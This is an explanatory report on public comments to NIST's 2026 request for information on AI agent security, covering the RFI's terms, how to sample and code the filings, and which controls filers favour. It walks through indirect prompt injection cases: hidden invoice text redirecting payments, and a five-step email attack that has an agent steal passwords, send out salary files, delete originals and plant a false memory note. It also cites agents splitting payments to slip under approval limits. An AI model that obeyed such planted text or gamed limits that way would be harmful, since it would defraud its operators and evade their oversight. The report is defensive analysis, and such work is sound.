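# What Public Comments to the US Government Reveal About Industry Views on AI Agent Security

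## The request for comment and the terms it uses

On 8 January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to make AI agents secure. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, software or services on someone's behalf. It can change a line of code or pay a bill, while a chatbot would only explain how. The notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), accepted comments until 9 March. NIST received more than 930 filings from companies, trade groups, researchers, civil-society groups and individuals. They are in a public file, or docket, numbered NIST-2025-0035.

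In a request for information (RFI), an agency asks the public to answer set questions without proposing a rule. Because all commenters had the same questions, readers of the docket can compare what companies that build agents say about security with what their customers, competitors and critics say.

### NIST and its AI centre

NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce, runs laboratories and writes technical guidance. It cannot license AI products or fine the companies that sell them. As authority for the RFI, NIST cited statutes that let it research measurement and best practice for AI, compile data and help industry improve product quality. In its announcement four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the agency said the answers would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices".

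Voluntary guidance means published practices that no one is legally required to follow, but it can become binding later. Federal agencies must apply NIST's security controls to their own systems, and large customers often write NIST documents into contracts. A company that sells agents to either therefore has a commercial interest in how the guidance is worded.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued the RFI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025. FedScoop read the change as a move away from the word "safety" and towards rapid development, but judged that the office's main role had stayed much the same. In staff slides from that month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

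The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in NIST documents from October 2026, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST published with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. The name almost certainly changed because President Trump decided to change the term that US documents use. He told the United Nations on 22 September that they would now say "Super Intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The next day NIST edited its general topic page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

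The new terms cover the same subject as the old ones. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch, and that it defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The October publication's definition of an "SI agent" repeats the RFI's description of an AI agent system almost word for word. Usage remains mixed, even on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, where an assessment from earlier in 2026 still carries the old name. Searches for the filings therefore need the terms "CAISI" and "AI agent", while searches for guidance from October 2026 onwards also need "CAISSI" and "SI agent".

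### What an RFI obliges an agency to do

Most binding federal regulations go through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments on it. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with an explanation, and it must respond to the significant comments, broadly those that raise a point serious enough to affect the outcome. A court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to respond to such a comment. Companies write their comments with this in mind, often setting out the arguments they would make in a lawsuit against the rule.

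An RFI does not oblige an agency to answer the comments it receives. NIST promised to consider all relevant comments that arrived on time and warned that it might not consider late ones, but it did not promise to answer any. The RFI contained only questions, so commenters had no draft to criticize.

Filers could recommend a standard, a research programme or their own product without having to show that the idea would hold up as law. NIST doesn't have to explain why it takes up one proposal and drops another, so when a request from the docket appears in later guidance, the filing may have influenced NIST, or NIST may already have had the idea.

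### The security terms, through one example

Suppose a company gives an agent access to the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, and lets it make payments from the company's bank account. The agent combines a language model, which takes in and produces text, with a harness, which NIST calls "scaffolding". The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes it context and carries out its tool calls. The harness passes the text of an email to the model. The model outputs a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The harness makes the payment, passes the result back to the model, and the loop starts again.

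Suppose a criminal sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that a new account must be paid today. A person would not see the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as its real instructions and may act on it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and treats them as orders. It is "indirect" because the criminal never has to talk to the agent. NIST also uses the broader term "hijacking". CAISI's technical staff had demonstrated such attacks before the RFI appeared.

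The company could try to stop the payment in several places.

A model-level defence relies on the model to recognise and refuse bad instructions. One such method, which NIST mentions, is an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer trains the model to rank its operator's instructions above anything it finds in an email. This training makes the model less likely to send a payment because of malicious instructions in an invoice, but cannot guarantee that it will refuse every time.

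A deterministic control is a fixed rule enforced outside the model. For example, the payment tool might reject any account that is not on a list of approved suppliers. The transfer to the criminal's account would then fail whatever the model decides. But the rule would also block a real supplier who has changed banks, and it would not stop an inflated invoice from a supplier already on the list.

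Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. This agent needs to read invoices and prepare payments, but not to open the payroll files or the chief executive's inbox. Sandboxing means running the agent in an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, so that an infected attachment opened there cannot reach the rest of the network. The company might also require a person to approve any payment above a set sum. NIST classes this as human oversight, and it works only if the person reads what they approve.

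Agent identity covers the credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. If an agent makes a payment using the finance director's password, the bank's records will show that the director made it. If the agent has its own credentials, the bank can see that an agent acted, on whose authority and up to what limit, and can cut off that agent without locking out the director. Zero trust, another term in the RFI, means checking every request afresh, even one from inside the company's own network.

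### The risks NIST included and those it left out

NIST confined the RFI to new risks that come from building a machine-learning model into a larger system, and divided them into three kinds.

- **Hostile input.** Someone feeds the model data designed to mislead it, as with the doctored invoice.
- **Insecure or tampered models.** Someone has interfered with the model before the company ever installs it. A backdoor, for instance, might make the model approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase.
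- **Uncompromised models that still cause harm.** Nobody attacks anything. Told to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, the agent pays the disputed ones too, or splits a large payment into small ones that fall below the approval limit. NIST's examples are "specification gaming", in which a system meets the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

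NIST classified data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, inconsistently. In the RFI, it grouped data poisoning with hostile input and limited the tampered-model heading to deliberate backdoors. In its announcement, it gave poisoned models as the example of an insecure model. Two filers could therefore follow NIST's wording and still place the same attack under different headings, which can mislead anyone who sorts filings by heading.

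NIST chose to include harm from uncompromised models as well as from hostile input and tampering, even though security work usually starts from an adversary. It tied harm from uncompromised models to the standard aims of information security, which are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody makes improper changes) and availability (systems keep working). An agent that makes an unauthorised payment damages the integrity of the company's accounts, whether or not an attacker caused it.

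The RFI covers agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, such as making a payment. NIST did not want comments on three topics unless the filer could link them directly to the security of agents: generative AI in general, chatbots and retrieval systems (which look up documents before answering) that do not act autonomously, and the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Tricking a company's payment agent is therefore within scope, but a criminal's use of their own agent to break into the company is not.

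NIST also set aside ordinary software flaws, such as faulty authentication, though it acknowledged that agents have them too.

### The questions and the priorities among them

NIST arranged 24 lettered questions, many with sub-questions, under five topics. For respondents "with limited bandwidth" it named nine to answer first.

| Topic | What NIST wanted to know | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
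| 1. Threats, risks and vulnerabilities | What is unique to agents; how threats vary with design and use; whether they hold back adoption; what changes when several agents work together | 1(a) unique threats; 1(d) change over time |
| 2. Security practices | Which controls work and how mature they are; how to patch agents; which existing guidelines apply | 2(a) controls; 2(e) existing guidelines |
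| 3. Assessing security | How to find weaknesses before release and detect incidents afterwards; what documentation model developers should pass on | 3(a) methods; 3(b) judging a particular system |
| 4. Deployment environments | How to restrict an agent's access, undo its actions, manage its dealings with outsiders and monitor it | 4(a) restricting access; 4(b) changing environments and reversing actions; 4(d) monitoring |
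| 5. Additional considerations | Where government collaboration and research would help most; what other countries and other fields do | None |

NIST said responses might inform its evaluations of AI capabilities, assessments of vulnerabilities, measurement methods and technical guidelines. It asked for concrete examples and case studies, and told respondents to state which questions they were answering, which makes the filings easier to compare.

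A filer answering 2(e) has to deal with NIST's existing documents, whose names and numbers recur in discussions of this subject. "SP" stands for Special Publication.

- The AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.
- SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems in general. A control overlay is a tailored set of controls added to such a catalogue for one kind of system, which could be AI agents.
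- SP 800-61 guides organisations in responding to cybersecurity incidents. The RFI does not mention it, but in November 2026 NIST listed it among the guidelines to update, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).
- SP 800-218A adapts NIST's secure software development practices to generative AI.

### How the questions steer the answers

In its first priority question, 1(a), NIST asked for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems". A security engineer who expects stolen passwords and unpatched servers to cause most losses would have to say so under 2(e) or ignore the instruction. The docket therefore probably leans towards novel threats. If many filings name prompt injection, that is good evidence that filers consider it a distinctive problem of agents, but weak evidence that it causes the most damage.

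NIST also suggested some answers in the RFI itself. Its background names least privilege, zero trust and instruction hierarchy as measures that organisations already use, and question 2(a) lists controls on the model, controls on the surrounding system and human oversight. A filer who endorses least privilege may therefore be drawing on experience or repeating NIST's wording. Filings deserve more weight when they rank one control above another or describe what happened when the filer tried a control.

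NIST did not ask whether agents need binding rules. The word "mandatory" appears once, in a sub-question of 3(c) about which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities, and in 5(b) NIST asked where government "collaboration" was most urgent. Lutnick had also said when he announced CAISI that "censorship and regulations" would no longer limit innovators, according to FedScoop. A company's silence about regulation in this docket is therefore weak evidence of what it would say about a bill in Congress. The word "identity" does not appear in the questions either. The closest item is a line about authentication mechanisms in 4(c), which is not on the priority list, so a filer who writes at length about agent identity chose to raise the subject.

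The request for comment was aimed at "AI agent developers, deployers, and computer security researchers". Anyone could reply, but that list omits people who might be harmed by an agent without using one. They come up only in a sub-question about an agent's dealings with third parties.

NIST said it would post all relevant comments that met the deadline without redaction, and advised filers to leave out confidential business information. The best evidence about how agents fail is likely to be in incident logs and internal test results, which companies have good reason to keep private. These conditions discouraged companies from submitting the most useful of the case studies NIST asked for. If a filing reports no failures of the filer's own products, the filer may have left them out on NIST's advice.

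## Counting and sampling the comments

Published counts of the comments differ by a factor of more than ten. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had commented, a figure it took from the docket when the comment period closed. Three months later, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, put the number of "substantive" comments at over 80. The Technology Policy Institute (TPI), a Washington think tank, published their roundup with an index of links to the filings.

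### What each count includes

The larger figure is the number of comments submitted, as shown on Regulations.gov, the government site that hosts the docket. It can include duplicates, late arrivals and off-topic messages that the agency never posts. The highest docket number in TPI's index is 0535. If the numbering ends soon after that, NIST left several hundred submissions unposted. Reporting a share of the docket therefore requires counting the posted comments first.

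The smaller figure depends on which comments Wallsten and Oh Lam judged "substantive", a term they do not define. They say only that they find the filings they selected "noteworthy". Their index has 75 links. Three lead to second attachments from Palantir, 10a Labs and the MIT researchers behind the AI Agent Index, which leaves 72 docket numbers. CrowdStrike has two of those, although NIST asked everyone to submit only once, so the 75 links cover 71 filers.

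That is under 8% of the comments received. Even if all 71 had asked NIST for the same thing, that would not show what the other 850 or so wanted. Wallsten and Oh Lam also give no tallies. They say "the single most common position" is that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, and they name six filers who hold it.

Several filings that look substantive are missing from the index:

- The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued that certifying agents one by one would miss harm that arises when they interact.
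- Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, wrote for an association of more than 270 computing research organisations. Their response is dated 11 March, two days after the deadline, which may explain its absence.
- The Center for Cybersecurity Policy published comments from two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition.
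- Piller (2026), in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, wrote as the founder of a small venture and argued that access controls at a system's perimeter cannot secure agents that work across many services.
- In The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), a little-known organisation called NIST's security framing "dangerously incomplete".

The Future of Life Institute, Piller and The Box Commons all argue that familiar security controls would leave serious dangers in place. This view is more critical than the one Wallsten and Oh Lam found most common, so their index may understate dissent, though five examples are too few to show by how much.

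CAISI published its own summary of the docket as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). One co-author, Peter Cihon, was the contact named in the RFI, so the office that wrote the questions also summarised the answers. The abstract reports wide agreement on several points but omits the number of comments and how they were chosen or grouped. "Widely agreed" could therefore mean most of 930 submissions or most of the few dozen that dealt with a point. Before citing a finding, a reader would need to check the body of the document for the number of comments behind it and for how the summary treats joint filings.

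### Who filed, and how to draw a sample

The table sorts the 71 filers in TPI's index by their main activity. Some could go in more than one row. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, build AI models and are also the largest cloud providers.

| Type of filer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of AI models and agents | 8 | Google, OpenAI, Cognition AI |
| Security and identity vendors | 8 | CrowdStrike, Okta, Cloudflare |
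| Other software, hardware, telecoms and data companies | 17 | Salesforce, Intel, Ericsson |
| Defence contractors and consultancies | 5 | Lockheed Martin, PwC |
| Banks | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 13 | TechNet, American Bankers Association |
| Think tanks and policy non-profits | 6 | Competitive Enterprise Institute, Partnership on AI |
| University researchers | 4 | Princeton, Wharton |
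| Standards bodies and government agencies | 3 | OpenID Foundation, California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Other groups and projects | 6 | HAI.AI, Aegis Protocol |

Companies and their associations make up 52 of the 71 entries, or 73%. No entry carries a private person's name, though the press count includes individuals. The index is a reasonable source on what large technology companies told NIST, but a poor guide to comments from the public.

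A better sampling method starts from the full list of posted comments, removes duplicates, sorts the filers into types like those above, and picks at random within each type. It covers every filing from types that are small and important, such as model developers. Sorting matters because a single percentage for the whole docket would mostly reflect the most numerous type of filer.

A simple random sample of 100 of the 930 filings would estimate the share that make a given request to within about plus or minus nine percentage points, 19 times out of 20. TPI's index is nearly as large as that sample, but this margin doesn't apply to it because Wallsten and Oh Lam chose the entries themselves rather than at random. Even with a random sample, NIST could learn only about those who chose to comment, not about the companies that didn't.

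### When one company stands behind several filings

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that large AI developers support, sent NIST a three-page filing. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), from the previous December, lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its undated *Membership* page names the same six companies as current members. The text of its home page names only the four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the membership page is more explicit.

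TPI lists separate filings from every member of the forum except Meta. Suppose the forum and those five companies all told NIST that prompt injection is a serious threat.

- Counting filings gives six.
- Counting the forum's filing once for each of its six members, and then adding the five companies' own filings, gives eleven.
- Counting companies gives six, and one of them, Meta, appears only through the forum.

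The third count is the most useful, provided it marks Meta's support as indirect. A joint filing is usually a text that every member can accept, and Meta might have put the point differently or left it out in a filing of its own. Meta's absence from the index also does not prove that it sent NIST nothing.

Trade associations add to the problem. TPI also lists filings from TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the software group BSA. Large technology companies often belong to several such bodies. A company that filed for itself and belonged to the forum and all four associations would be represented in six filings. If this were true of all five forum members that filed separately, ten filings would partly represent the same five companies. Comparing the associations' member lists from around March 2026 would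 show the actual overlap. Current lists may differ because companies join and leave, but web archives often hold older copies.

Ownership can hide a link too. Cisco and Splunk have separate entries in the index, and Cisco owns Splunk.

A count of docket numbers can also understate the number of commenters. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, two large associations, filed jointly and would be counted once. A well-known name can make a filing seem to represent a broader group than it does. TPI lists one filing under the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in and granting access online. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it came on behalf of the threat-modelling subgroup of one of the foundation's community groups. A coder should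 record that subgroup as the commenter.

### A coding sheet, filled in for one filing

A coding sheet is a form that a reader fills in the same way for every filing, so that the results can be compared. For this docket it needs five fields: the question answered, the claim, the evidence offered, the request made and the product the filer sells. The first four need a separate row for each claim, because a filing may support one claim with test results and offer no evidence for another. The product needs to be recorded only once per filing.

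The sheet below is for the Frontier Model Forum's filing. NIST asked for question numbers, but the forum gave none, so the first column is a coder's judgement. The forum also listed its claims and requests separately, so a coder decided how to pair them.

| Question | Claim | Evidence offered | Request made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Prompt injection is unsolved and a core cause of harmful actions by agents | Link to a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre; no test results | Research on resisting prompt injection, with attacks tested in realistic environments |
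| 1(a) | Agents' broad access to tools and data makes leaks harder to contain | No figures or incidents | Guidance on tool access and privileges |
| 1(a) | Poisoned training data can plant behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it | Link to Microsoft research on detecting backdoors | A passing call for ways to test model integrity |
| 1(a) | Unsafe configuration can turn one manipulated prompt into a wider breach | No figures or incidents | Guidance on tool access and privileges |
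| 1(e) | Interaction between agents brings new risks and new opportunities for defenders | No figures or incidents | Guidance on secure interaction |
| 2(a) | Agents need deterministic controls combined with defences that use reasoning | Links to published defences, one of them from Meta | None specific |
| 3(a) | Agents are hard to test for weaknesses | Link to an Anthropic article on evaluations | Evaluation frameworks from CAISI and advice on using them |
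| 5(c) | High-stakes uses call for high reliability | No figures or incidents | Work on reliability by "the broader security ecosystem" |

The forum itself sells no products. Its members sell models, agents and security tools, and the forum links to announcements of two security tools, OpenAI's Aardvark and Anthropic's Claude Code Security.

The evidence column has the least in it. The forum reports no measurements or incidents of its own, and ten of the 15 web pages it links to are on its members' sites. Its claims may well be right, but on this evidence they count as the shared opinion of six companies with relevant experience. A filing that described a failed defence and gave the failure rate would deserve more weight, even if it came from a much smaller company.

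A second person should code some of the same filings without seeing the first person's sheets. If they disagree about a filing, the category is probably unclear. For instance, Wallsten and Oh Lam list the forum as answering "primarily 1, 3, and 5", but the sheet above also has an entry under topic 2.

That entry is also incomplete. Wallsten and Oh Lam name the forum among filers who argue for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. The forum did call for deterministic controls, but it wanted them combined with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", which a coder working from the roundup would miss.

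The docket copy is the better source when the wording matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their article, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, as a "lightly adapted version" of the filing by Perplexity, an AI search company. The article is easier to find and cite, but its wording may differ from what NIST received.

### Checking an index against the text

TPI's index lists the questions that each filer answered, but using it as a coding sheet risks missing some answers. For Anthropic, Wallsten and Oh Lam list six lettered questions: 1(a), 2(a), 2(c), 4(a), 4(c) and 5(c). Anthropic (2026) answered eleven, each under its own heading, including 1(d), 1(e), 4(e), 5(a) and 5(b), which the index omits.

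Whoever compiled the index entry, or the software they used, probably searched for question numbers with brackets. Anthropic wrote its headings without brackets, as in "1d", but used brackets in cross-references between answers, as in "Question 2(a)". The six questions in the index are exactly the ones that appear with brackets somewhere in the comment.

The answers missing from the index are important. Under 5(b), Anthropic told NIST that government should put measurement and information-sharing ahead of "prescriptive technical mandates". Under 4(e), it explained how it thinks agents should identify themselves to websites. Someone who relied on the index could wrongly report that Anthropic had not answered the question about government's role.

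Other entries are less precise. For many filers, including Google and JPMorgan Chase, Wallsten and Oh Lam list only whole topics instead of individual questions, often with the word "primarily". They also list the same twelve questions for OpenAI and for one of CrowdStrike's two entries. The match could be chance, since nine of the twelve are the ones NIST asked people to answer first, but it is a reason to check both filings. The index works well for finding filings, but any statement about what a filer did or did not answer should come from the filing itself.

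### What silence on a question shows

NIST told respondents that they need not answer every question, which explains most of the gaps. TPI's index lists 31 filers as answering 1(a), the first priority question, and four as answering 5(d), on how other countries approach the problem. Companies may have views on other countries' policies on agents but have skipped 5(d) because it was not on NIST's priority list.

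A filer may address a subject without giving it a heading. Anthropic has no section on topic 3, how to assess an agent's security, but under 5(b) it calls the lack of tools for measuring security a significant gap and asks for tests that resemble real deployments. A coder who looked only at headings would record that Anthropic did not address a subject it treats as a priority. Coders can avoid this error by searching the whole filing for the subject, in several wordings, before marking a question as unanswered.

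A filer's silence on a topic is more informative when the filer had a clear reason to comment. According to the index, Twilio, Autodesk and PwC each answered all 24 questions. If a filer answered 23 and skipped the one closest to its main product, the omission would be worth following up, but it wouldn't reveal the reason. The company might have left the point to its trade association or withheld an answer to protect confidential information.

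Gaps in the answers also affect how to report agreement. According to Riggs and colleagues' abstract, commenters widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. NIST asked about that in 1(c), which was not a priority question, and TPI's index lists only nine filers as answering it. Others may have addressed it elsewhere in their comments. If a reader found that eight of those nine saw a barrier, it would be accurate to write "eight of the nine filers listed as answering". Writing "89% of commenters" would attribute a view to hundreds who never gave one, and dividing eight by 930 would count them all as disagreeing.

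## Finding what filers agree on

In AI 800-5, NIST's May 2026 summary of the docket, Riggs and colleagues report three points of wide agreement: agents bring new security threats, security concerns hold back adoption, and basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters also named roles for government, including providing implementation guidance, helping with information sharing and promoting standards.

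The think tank CNAS, which is missing from TPI's index, made much the same three points. It wrote that many of the security questions are old, that agents add new ones, and that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall or move too fast until there is a serious breach.

These points are broad enough to cover filers who disagree with each other. For example, the third point, "still apply but need adapting", fits two different positions. The Cybersecurity Coalition, in comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, treated agents as an evolution of existing technology and asked NIST to build on existing standards. Greenstadt and colleagues, writing for the computing research bodies CCC and CRA (2026), called current security models "inadequate for autonomous agents".

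Filers also gave different accounts of what holds back adoption. CCIA (2026) told NIST that adoption is "primarily hindered by rigid legacy infrastructure", meaning older systems without the interfaces an agent needs. It also complained of a lack of standard tests. TechNet (2026) stressed that organisations have no consistent way to identify agents. Anthropic said companies in regulated industries can't measure how much of a problem prompt injection is for them. Each of these problems would need a different response from NIST. NIST had suggested in the RFI that security problems could slow adoption, so some of the agreement on that point may echo the RFI.

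### How TPI's summary differs

Wallsten and Oh Lam drew ten takeaways from the filings they selected. The table sets them beside the abstract of AI 800-5.

| Subject | AI 800-5 abstract | TPI's takeaways |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents are different | They present novel threats | They differ in category from both software and chatbots |
| Adoption | Security concerns are a barrier | No takeaway |
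| Existing security practice | Principles need adapting | NIST should extend its existing frameworks |
| Leading threat | None named | Indirect prompt injection |
| Controls | None named | Least privilege, isolation, monitoring, human oversight scaled to the stakes |
| Agent identity and the origin of data | Not mentioned | One takeaway each |
| What government should do | Guidance, information-sharing, standards | Voluntary guidance (the trade associations' request), benchmarks, a vulnerability database |

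An abstract has room for only a few findings, so a gap in the middle column doesn't mean Riggs and colleagues found no agreement on that subject. But the row on existing practice obscures a difference, because a filer could think that old principles still hold and yet want NIST to write a new framework around them.

Wallsten and Oh Lam's strongest claim is that indirect prompt injection is "the consensus #1 threat", but some filers in their own index put something else first. The OpenID Foundation subgroup says the most pressing threat is people giving agents their own passwords, keys and session cookies, which it calls "not a novel technical exploit". Anthropic called agents that cause harm without being compromised "the central case". The Frontier Model Forum called prompt injection only "one of the biggest challenges". The safer finding is that filers with very different products name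 prompt injection as a serious problem.

### Why filers treat agents as different from other software

In its filing, which Cybersecurity Dive summarised, BSA gave four reasons: agents act autonomously, switch between tools, retain information and behave non-deterministically. Other filings help explain why each matters.

When someone manipulates an ordinary program or a chatbot, the bad output usually has to mislead a person before it does damage, and that person may notice. An agent can act on the bad output directly. TechNet described the path from manipulation to real-world effect as shorter, faster and often harder to see.

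BSA said that switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult. A security team can write fixed rules for a payroll program because it knows which databases the program will use. An agent with a calendar, a file store and a browser chooses among them as it works. TechNet warned that a series of individually harmless steps can together cause harm. Anthropic pointed out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change it after a customer has approved it. Because the tool's output goes straight into the model's context, a compromised tool can also deliver a prompt injection.

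When an agent retains memory, an attack can take effect long after it occurs. For example, an agent might read a document containing a false statement and save the statement as fact. A filter may have checked the document when it arrived and found nothing wrong. When the agent acts on the statement weeks later, the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted context, as Anthropic explained. An agent can also save its own mistaken inference and act on it later, without any attacker.

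Non-deterministic behaviour means the same input can produce different outputs, which limits what testing can prove. If an agent refuses a malicious instruction in all 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would obey about 30 of every 1,000 such instructions.

BSA concluded that "rule-based security controls" struggle with this behaviour, yet many other filers want more fixed rules. The two positions are compatible because, although nobody can write a rule for everything a model might try, a deterministic control only has to block a particular result. Mallah (2026) argued in *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute's filing, that such a control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason".

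Each of BSA's four features already exists in other software. Payroll software pays people automatically, browsers run code from unknown sources, and databases store information. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that filers usually point to the combination, and their version of the list adds delegated authority and machine speed. The combination matters because, for example, a false note in memory does little harm if the system can't act on it.

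### What the shared controls would stop

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the set of controls filers recommend most is least privilege, isolation and control of the agent while it runs. Filers also often ask for rollback (undoing an agent's actions) and human approval of high-stakes steps.

Suppose an office agent prepares meetings. It reads email and a shared drive, runs small scripts to convert attachments, keeps notes for later and sends messages. An attacker emails it an agenda with a script attached and hidden text that tells the agent to:

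1. run the script, which searches the computer for saved passwords and uploads them;
2. find the salary files on the shared drive;
3. email those files to an outside address;
4. delete the originals;
5. save a note that the address belongs to the company's auditors, who should receive all future financial reports.

**Least privilege** would stop step 2, because preparing meetings doesn't require access to salary files. It would also stop step 4 if the agent could read the drive but not change it. CCIA gave a similar example of an agent that reads reports and should not be able to delete them. However, the attacker could instead ask for the board papers, which the agent does need. Anthropic noted that a general-purpose agent needs broad access by design, which means relying more on other controls.

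**Sandboxing** would stop step 1 by running the script in an isolated environment with no saved passwords and no outgoing connection. Anthropic singled out control of outgoing traffic because data has to pass through that control to leave the system. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, prefers virtual machines to containers. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let the script escape. Neither virtual machines nor containers would stop step 3, because the company has deliberately given the agent a way to send email.

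**Monitoring with rollback** would limit the damage from step 4. If an agent that usually opens five files before a meeting opens 300 and starts deleting them, the monitoring system suspends it and the company restores the files. Elastic proposed something like this, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. But rollback can't recall the email. Mallah made the same point about sent messages and settled payments, and recommended holding outward-facing actions in a queue before the agent carries them out. He also wanted monitoring systems to be able to shut an agent down, since an alert may reach a person too late.

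**Human approval** would stop step 3 if the company required it for attachments to new outside addresses and the reviewer looked at the files. Anthropic warned that people who see too many requests start clicking through them, which is one reason to reserve approval for high-stakes actions. CCIA would require approval for financial transfers and system changes but not for routine, low-risk tasks such as retrieving information. Under that rule, the agent could collect the salary files without approval, and the review at step 3 would be the only human check.

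Step 5 is the hardest to stop because saving a note looks harmless and probably wouldn't need approval. Next month the agent would ask permission to send a financial report to "the auditors", and a busy manager might well agree. Rollback would help only if the company restored the agent's notes along with its files. TechNet asked NIST to cover "memory and state handling", but the most common recommendations deal more with access and actions than with what an agent remembers.

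### The request to extend existing frameworks

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was to add agent-specific material to NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. In a short description of its filing, BSA (2026) wrote of "modernizing, but not replacing, traditional cybersecurity defenses". Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet and the two banking associations made similar requests.

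There are practical reasons for this. A company that already follows SP 800-53 has staff who know its controls, records that show compliance, and contracts that refer to it. A separate framework for agents would require a second set of records, and someone would have to work out where the two frameworks overlapped.

An overlay would leave the catalogue unchanged and explain how to apply it to agents. Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how often to review accounts. An overlay can fill those blanks, select the controls that matter most, add stricter versions and give guidance specific to the technology. Some controls already cover agents. The one on least privilege applies to users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. It doesn't specify how finely to divide an agent's permissions or how long they should last.

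The table shows what an overlay could contain, matching existing controls to points in the filings.

| SP 800-53 control | What an agent overlay could add | Filing it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Separate permission for each tool, which expires unless someone renews it | Mallah |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Credentials of the agent's own, so that it never uses a person's password | OpenID Foundation |
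| SC-7, boundary protection | A list of approved destinations for the agent's traffic | Mallah |
| AU-3, content of audit records | A record of the agent's plan and each tool call, as well as the result | Mallah |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Checks on tool use while the agent runs | TechNet |
| CP-10, system recovery | A way to restore the agent's memory to an earlier state | TechNet |

Half of these rows draw on the Future of Life Institute's filing, so the request to build on existing frameworks doesn't come only from industry. Mallah accepted that least privilege, zero trust and layered defence apply to agents, but he found three gaps in NIST's frameworks. They assume a fixed set of places to attack and predictable outputs, they don't specify whose instructions prevail when the user, developer and platform conflict, and they don't address harm that emerges when many agents interact. An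 overlay could narrow the first two gaps, but the third is harder because organisations usually apply SP 800-53 to one system at a time.

Filers who want to extend the frameworks also differ on what an extension should require. Mallah asked for a mandatory "AI Bill of Materials", a list of every model, tool and outside component in an agent, with each one's origin and known flaws. The trade associations wanted voluntary guidance. NIST was already working on overlays for AI systems when it issued the RFI, so filers who asked for an overlay were partly encouraging it to continue that work.

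### Telling agreement from shared wording

Two filers agree on a requirement if they would demand the same thing of the same agent. When both use the same phrase, a reader can test whether they agree by replacing the phrase with the rule each filer proposes and applying both rules to the same case.

CCIA and Mallah both call for human oversight. CCIA wants a person to confirm high-impact actions such as financial transfers. For highly autonomous systems, where confirmation in real time "may be impractical", it would accept review afterwards, as long as people could stop or change the operation. It also suggests limiting agents to a catalogue of actions approved in advance. Under these proposals, a retailer could let its agent answer several thousand customer emails overnight and grant refunds within set limits, then have staff review the results in the morning.

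Mallah wanted explicit human authorisation for irreversible or outward-facing actions. Emails to customers are outward-facing, so the agent could draft replies overnight but could not send them until a person authorised them. He also wanted organisations to verify that their staff could still take control, because "Nominal authority is not functional capacity". A coder who recorded only that both filers support human oversight would miss their disagreement over whether the retailer can run this agent unattended.

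The term "risk-based" causes a similar problem. TechNet used it to argue that NIST should set security outcomes in proportion to the risk and let developers choose how to reach them. Mallah also wanted scrutiny to rise with risk, and both approaches would treat a meeting scheduler more lightly than an agent with access to a bank account. But unlike TechNet, he wanted people with no commercial interest in the agent to identify the risks.

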